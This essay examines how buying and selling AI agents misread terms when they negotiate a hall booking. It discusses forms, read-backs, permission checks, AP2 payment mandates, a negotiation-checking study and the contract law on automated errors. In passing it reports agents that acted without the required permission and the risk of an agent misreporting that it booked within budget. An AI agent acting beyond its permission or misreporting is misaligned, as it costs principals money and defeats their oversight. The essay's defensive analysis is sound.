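Suppose the principal writes "next Friday" in a message to her agent on Wednesday, 7 October. She could mean the 9th or the 16th. If the agent has to enter a date in a form, it must choose one, and she can see its choice. The hall's agent fills in the same form for its offer, and a simple program compares the two forms.

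| Term | Principal's mandate | Hall's offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 October 2026 | 16 October 2026 | Match |
| Number of guests | 60 | Up to 80 | Match |
| Total with all charges | At most 500 euros | 620 euros | Over the limit |
| Chairs and cleaning | Included | Included | Match |
| Free cancellation | Not stated | For 48 hours after booking | Nothing to compare |
| Other conditions | Not stated | "Quiet in the courtyard after ten" | Nothing to compare |

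The form removes the misunderstanding about "the usual charges", because the hall's agent has to add them up. An agent or a person still has to read the sentence in the last row and decide whether it matters. The comparison also can't reveal an error in the mandate. If the buying agent enters 9 October there, the program will report a match for the wrong Friday.

Both sides need the same definition of each field. Liang and Xu found contracts in which an agent had entered a unit price as the total. The two sides also have to agree in advance whether the form or the free text counts when they disagree. Otherwise the hall's agent could enter 500 as the total, mention "the usual charges" in the notes, and later claim 620.

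### Read-backs and questions

A read-back catches a misunderstanding only if the receiver states its own interpretation. If the receiver replies "Agreed, 500 plus the usual charges", it only repeats what the hall's agent said, and the misunderstanding goes unnoticed. The agents should also treat the deal as open until the hall's agent has confirmed the read-back. Otherwise, the correction may come after they have committed.

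The hall can't correct an error about what the principal wants. The buying agent should therefore read her instruction back to her before it starts: "I'll look for a hall on Friday, 16 October, for at most 500 euros in total." She would notice if the agent had the wrong Friday or had taken 500 as the number of guests. She might not notice that the message leaves out the guest in a wheelchair, because she left him out of her instruction too.

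Both practices have some support. Clearer wording reduced misreadings in the tests by Yang and colleagues, and questions at handoffs improved results in *AgentAsk*. But neither test had agents read back a price, and the hall's agent might confirm a read-back without comparing it with the price list.

The buying agent also needs a rule for when to ask the principal. If a misreading would cost 120 euros and a question takes 3 euros' worth of her time, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a misreading is above 2.5%. Asking the hall's agent costs much less, so the buying agent should try that first.

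The weak point is that the agent has to estimate the chance of a misreading. If it is sure that the charges are included, it will never ask. Some triggers should therefore not depend on its doubts. For example, a rule could require it to ask whenever an offer lacks a single total or the payment is nonrefundable. Writing such a rule into the agent's instructions isn't enough, since agents in Liu's benchmark sometimes acted without the required permission. Software would enforce the rule by holding back the acceptance until approval arrives.

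### A check before the acceptance goes out

The same software can compare the hall's total with the limit and block an acceptance at 620 euros. It should get the limit directly from the principal, because an agent's copy could already be wrong. It should take the total from the hall's form, because the buying agent would enter 500 euros.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes a checking layer for agents that communicate over A2A and use tools through MCP. A program checks each message against the rules of the negotiation. If a message breaks a firm rule, for instance by changing the deadline, the program returns it to the sender with an error. If a message is valid but suspicious, the program forwards it with a note. The program also records every message and decision.

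The August 2026 paper presents a design and reports results for two agents that had to divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. In the basic version, the first agent valued A at two points a unit and B at one, and the second valued them the other way round. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, they earn 400 points together. An even split of both goods yields only 300 points, or 75% of the best result, though it looks fair.

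Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations for each combination of model and condition. The last two columns cover only negotiations that the software recorded as deals.

| Model | Condition | Deals recorded | Average share of best result | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free text | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format and checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
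| Llama 4 Scout | Free text | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format and checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The fixed format clearly improved the average result for Scout but not for the smaller model. Adding the checks didn't clearly change the average for either model. The checks made the smaller model's results much less variable, while the difference for Scout is small enough to be chance. Albayaydh and Zhao describe less variable results as the main benefit, but they don't report how often the program returned or flagged a message, so it is hard to tell how the checks produced this benefit.

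The software recorded no deal in three of the smaller model's free-text negotiations. Reading them showed that the agents had agreed in two, but the software missed it because the word "ACCEPT" was absent or on the wrong line. In the third, an agent had added "ACCEPT" to its own counter-offer. A separate field for acceptance would have prevented the first two errors and made the third easy to detect.

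The experiment has little bearing on the hall booking because its rules covered the order of turns, the deadline and whether the shares added up, but not a principal's limit. An offer of 620 euros would have counted as valid. One of the proposed warnings would also cause many false alarms in ordinary bargaining, because it flags any offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one, such as when a buyer goes from 400 to 450 euros.

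The study has other weaknesses. Both models are small by current standards, and each negotiated only with a copy of itself. Albayaydh and Zhao didn't measure delay or cost. In a third task, three agents had to divide up jobs and succeeded in only one of 24 attempts, partly because of how the researchers had set up the task. The paper is also visibly unfinished, and its reference list still contains a note to check one title.

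Albayaydh and Zhao place their program between the two agents, where it needs only rules that both sides know. A program that checks against a principal's mandate would need her secret limit, so she would want it on her own side. The repair experiments by Zhou and colleagues are better evidence that such checks can work, as long as developers know in advance what a message has to contain.

### What a payment signature covers

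Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with the moment of payment. It relies on digital signatures, which show that the holder of a secret key approved a particular record and that nobody has changed it since. *Agents of Commerce*, an article on an earlier version, describes three kinds of signed record. Version 0.2 of the specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, has two: a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers what it may pay. Either can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, approving one particular order.

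If the principal won't be present at the purchase, the hall booking would go like this:

1. The buying agent turns her request into open mandates with conditions such as the date and a maximum of 500 euros. The mandates name the agent's own key, so no other agent can use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, without a language model, shows her the mandates, and she approves them. The mandates then carry a signature that others can check.
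3. The agent negotiates, and the hall signs a record of the final order.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this order. They contain a hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
5. The company that holds her payment details checks the signatures and the conditions for payment. If everything fits, it releases a credential for this purchase.
6. The hall checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets her conditions. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to the order.
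7. The hall and the processor return signed receipts, which report either success or an error.

If the user is present, she sees the final order and approves the closed mandates herself. Whether or not she is present, ordinary code must do the checking, even at a company that uses language models for other work.

These steps would stop a payment of 620 euros under a signed limit of 500, even if no agent remembered the limit. They also reduce the risk of paying twice, because the agent may not present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt was rejected. However, version 0.2 excludes passing mandates from one shopping agent to another, so it doesn't yet cover a buying agent that hands the job to a separate payment agent.

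The larger gap is in the first step, because the AP2 specification leaves open how the agent works out what the user wants. One aim of AP2 is that a merchant can be sure a request reflects the user's true intent, without errors or hallucinations. But if the agent writes "9 October" by mistake and the principal approves it without noticing, the hall will be booked for the wrong Friday even though every signature is valid and every check passes.

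A signature also can't settle what a term means. The hall might sign an order for 500 euros and then collect another 120 at the door for cleaning, because its owner doesn't count cleaning as part of the price. According to the specification, the verified records can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. That helps against a forged order, but it doesn't show that they understood the terms the same way. In a dispute over a misreading, the record may even count against the principal, since it shows that she approved the words. The specification gives examples of purchases but no results from real ones.

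### What the safeguards cost

Agents can read details back to each other in seconds, but the person the buying agent acts for may need hours to answer a question, and the hall may take another booking in the meantime. The buying agent could ask the hall to hold the room until she replies. With an open mandate, she approves the conditions beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to wait for her, but no person sees the final offer.

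Asking about everything also tires the person who has to approve it. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the rejection rate fell from about 17% to about 5% as attention faded. If a principal's attention to purchases faded the same way, she would end up catching 5% of the bad ones when she had to approve every purchase. If software forwarded only a few doubtful purchases, she would catch 17% of the bad ones among them. Forwarding only doubtful purchases would catch more overall as long as the software forwarded at least 30% of the bad ones. The figures come from programming and can only illustrate the trade-off, but they suggest that more approval requests can reduce protection.

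The wording of a request for confirmation probably matters as well. A principal who reads "620 euros in total, your limit is 500" can see that the booking is over her limit, which she couldn't tell from "Confirm booking?" alone.

Strict forms can also block good deals. A hall that charges for heating by use can't state an exact total, so the program would reject it even if it were the cheapest. A field for the highest possible total would solve this case, but another hall will have a condition that doesn't fit any field. In Liu's benchmark, stricter instructions also led the agent to make far fewer deals.

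Cancelling in time is the cheapest way to reverse a mistake. When an agent books a hall, for example, a program can take the amount paid from the bank and the cancellation deadline from the hall's form, and send the principal "620 euros paid, limit 500, free cancellation until Friday at six". Unlike a report from the agent that it "booked within budget", this message doesn't depend on how the agent understood the deal.

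### When American law lets a person out

If the principal misses the deadline and wants her 120 euros back, the starting point in the United States would be the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999). This model text takes effect where a state enacts it, as Arizona did in *44-7010. Effect of change or error* (Arizona State Legislature). Under the act, an "electronic agent" is a tool, and its actions count as those of the person who uses it. Two such agents can form a contract that no person has reviewed, so the booking at 620 euros would at first sight bind the principal.

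The act lets a person undo an error made while dealing with the other side's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, but only if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, the person must promptly notify the other side and return or destroy whatever they received, as instructed. They must also not have benefited from what they received. The official comment mentions a confirmation screen as a way to provide the chance to correct an error, so a seller that asks customers to confirm their orders gains some legal protection.

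Here the principal's agent, not the principal herself, misread the hall's offer. The comment treats an error by an electronic agent as a system error and generally leaves it to the law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood read the rule more broadly in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, writing that customers can reverse a purchase if their shopping agent gave them no means to prevent or correct the error, and that the provider can't exclude this right by contract. Their reading would encourage providers to add a review step, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "error made by the individual". They also say the practical effect of these rules is largely untested.

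Another rule in the act might make read-backs legally useful. If two parties agree to use a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have detected by following it. The act's definition of such procedures includes acknowledgments, so a read-back could qualify. But the rule covers changes and errors in transmission, not misunderstandings of a message like "500 plus the usual charges", which arrived exactly as the hall's agent sent it.

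The remaining option is the law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood give the test from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a standard summary of American contract law. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and have a material effect that harms the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of it. In addition, the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

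Their example is an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the agent had noted that the guest was coming for the conference in Texas. Similarly, a bare "agreed" would give the hall no sign that the buyer had misunderstood the price, whereas "Agreed: 500 euros in total" would. A read-back could therefore help the principal even if the hall's agent ignored it.

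Stern and Greenwood also raise the harder question of whether people accept the risk of errors simply by using an agent known to make them. If courts decide that they do, a principal will seldom win in court, even when the misreading is clear.

### A price 250 times too high

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply the law of mistake to two trading programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. In April 2017, it changed some passwords but failed to update its trading program, which could then no longer fetch prices from other exchanges. This indirectly caused the exchange to automatically buy ether for two customers who had traded with borrowed money.

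B2C2's program was on the other side of these trades. Its programmer had entered a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market price was about 0.04, so the program could keep running even if it found too few orders on the exchange. In 13 trades, the customers' accounts paid about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had traded by mistake. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side did not know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. Neither side knew about the trades before they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

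The majority looked at what the programmers knew and intended. Both programs were deterministic, so the same input always led to the same output, and what a program did could be traced to its programmer's intentions. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the question was whether the programmer knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and acted to exploit this. Knowledge gained later also counted, up to the moment of the contract. B2C2's programmer had no such knowledge, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

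One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. The Singapore Law Review reports his view that a court could set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would find it obvious that a fundamental error had occurred. A price 250 times too high easily meets that test. But even this more generous rule would do little for the principal, because a price of 620 euros for a hall isn't an obvious error.

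The majority's reasoning fits language models badly. No programmer wrote a rule for how the buying agent or the hall's agent should handle the phrase "the usual charges", and either agent might respond differently the next time. One company trained the model, another may have built the booking service, and the hall's owner wrote a few instructions, so it is unclear whose knowledge a judge should examine. The majority's approach would still work in some cases. If several customers had complained about the phrase and the owner kept using it to profit from the confusion, a court could, without looking inside the model, find that the owner knew about the confusion.

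The judgment also distinguishes mistakes about a term from mistakes about the circumstances. In an 1871 English case that the court discusses, a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. That belief alone did not free him from the contract, even if the seller knew of it, unless the age of the oats was part of the deal. The buying agent's error is about the price, which is a term. The agent that bought a second snowboard in Project Deal knew what it was buying and lacked only a fact about its principal, so this part of the law would not have helped the principal.

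### A model law for unexpected actions

The United Nations commission on international trade law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published a guide to it in 2025 (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law binds nobody until a state enacts it. Unlike the reasoning in *Quoine*, it expressly covers systems that are not deterministic. It attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. That person cannot avoid attribution solely because the result was unexpected.

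An optional article softens the rule. The other party can't rely on an action if two conditions are met:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The article covers systems that work as designed but still produce a surprising result, and many misreadings fit that description. But the first condition may become harder to meet as evidence of such errors accumulates. A hall could argue that anyone who uses a language model must expect it to misread an offer sometimes. The guide says that information about a system's design and operation can be relevant, so a provider's warning that its agent makes mistakes might weaken the user's case. The second condition raises the same difficulty as the American test, because the hall saw only the word "agreed".

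It is also uncertain whether a hall's agent could "know" something on its owner's behalf, for example if the agent's written reasoning contains the sentence "the buyer seems to think cleaning is included". UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to determine a party's state of mind when a system acts for it, but left the matter to judges.

Businesses don't have to wait for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer clauses that companies can add to their own contracts. The May 2026 text is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not approved. It gives three possible definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the choice could decide who pays for an error:

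- The action falls outside limits written into the contract. The hall would have had to agree to the 500-euro limit beforehand.
- The parties could not reasonably have expected the action. The outcome would then depend on how common a court thinks such errors are.
- The action departs from the settings the user chose. The principal would escape the booking at 620 euros, but the hall would bear the risk of a limit it couldn't see.

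Some of the clauses require the user to notify the other side promptly, and under one the deal stands if the notice comes late. That is fair to a hall that has turned other customers away, but it helps little with silent failures, since the user can't report an error she hasn't noticed. The clauses also require an earlier agreement between the parties or the rules of a shared platform, and an agent that contacts a hall for the first time may have neither.

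### Tool or agent

Both the American act and UNCITRAL's guide treat an automated system as a tool. The hall therefore only has to know whose system it is dealing with, and the loss falls on the person who chose to use the system and might have chosen a better one.

Stern and Greenwood agree that software can't be a legal agent, but argue that the company providing it may be one. A court would consider the terms of service, how the customer set up the software, and what the company told third parties. If the company is the customer's agent, it has a fiduciary duty to act in her best interests within the scope of their relationship. She might then be able to recover the 120 euros from the company.

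The choice between these views may matter less than it seems in the dispute with the hall. Under agency law, a third party can often hold the principal to a deal if it reasonably believed the agent was allowed to make it, a rule known as apparent authority. A secret limit doesn't make that belief unreasonable, so the principal would probably owe 620 euros either way. If she learns of the price and holds her party there anyway, a court might also find that she ratified the deal, meaning that she approved it afterwards. UNCITRAL's guide says its rule on attribution isn't meant to displace agency law, so a court could apply both.

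The best argument for agency law is that the provider can add a confirmation step or a limit check for all its customers at once, while a customer can't change the software. But some of an agent's duties are hard to apply to software, including the duty to pass on what the agent knows, which Kolt discusses. Loyalty is also doubtful when the seller provides the agent, as in the airline example from *Agents Aren't Agents*. Stern and Greenwood found that some providers' terms of service already state that an agency relationship exists. Other providers may prefer to call themselves independent contractors because an agent's duties are so demanding.
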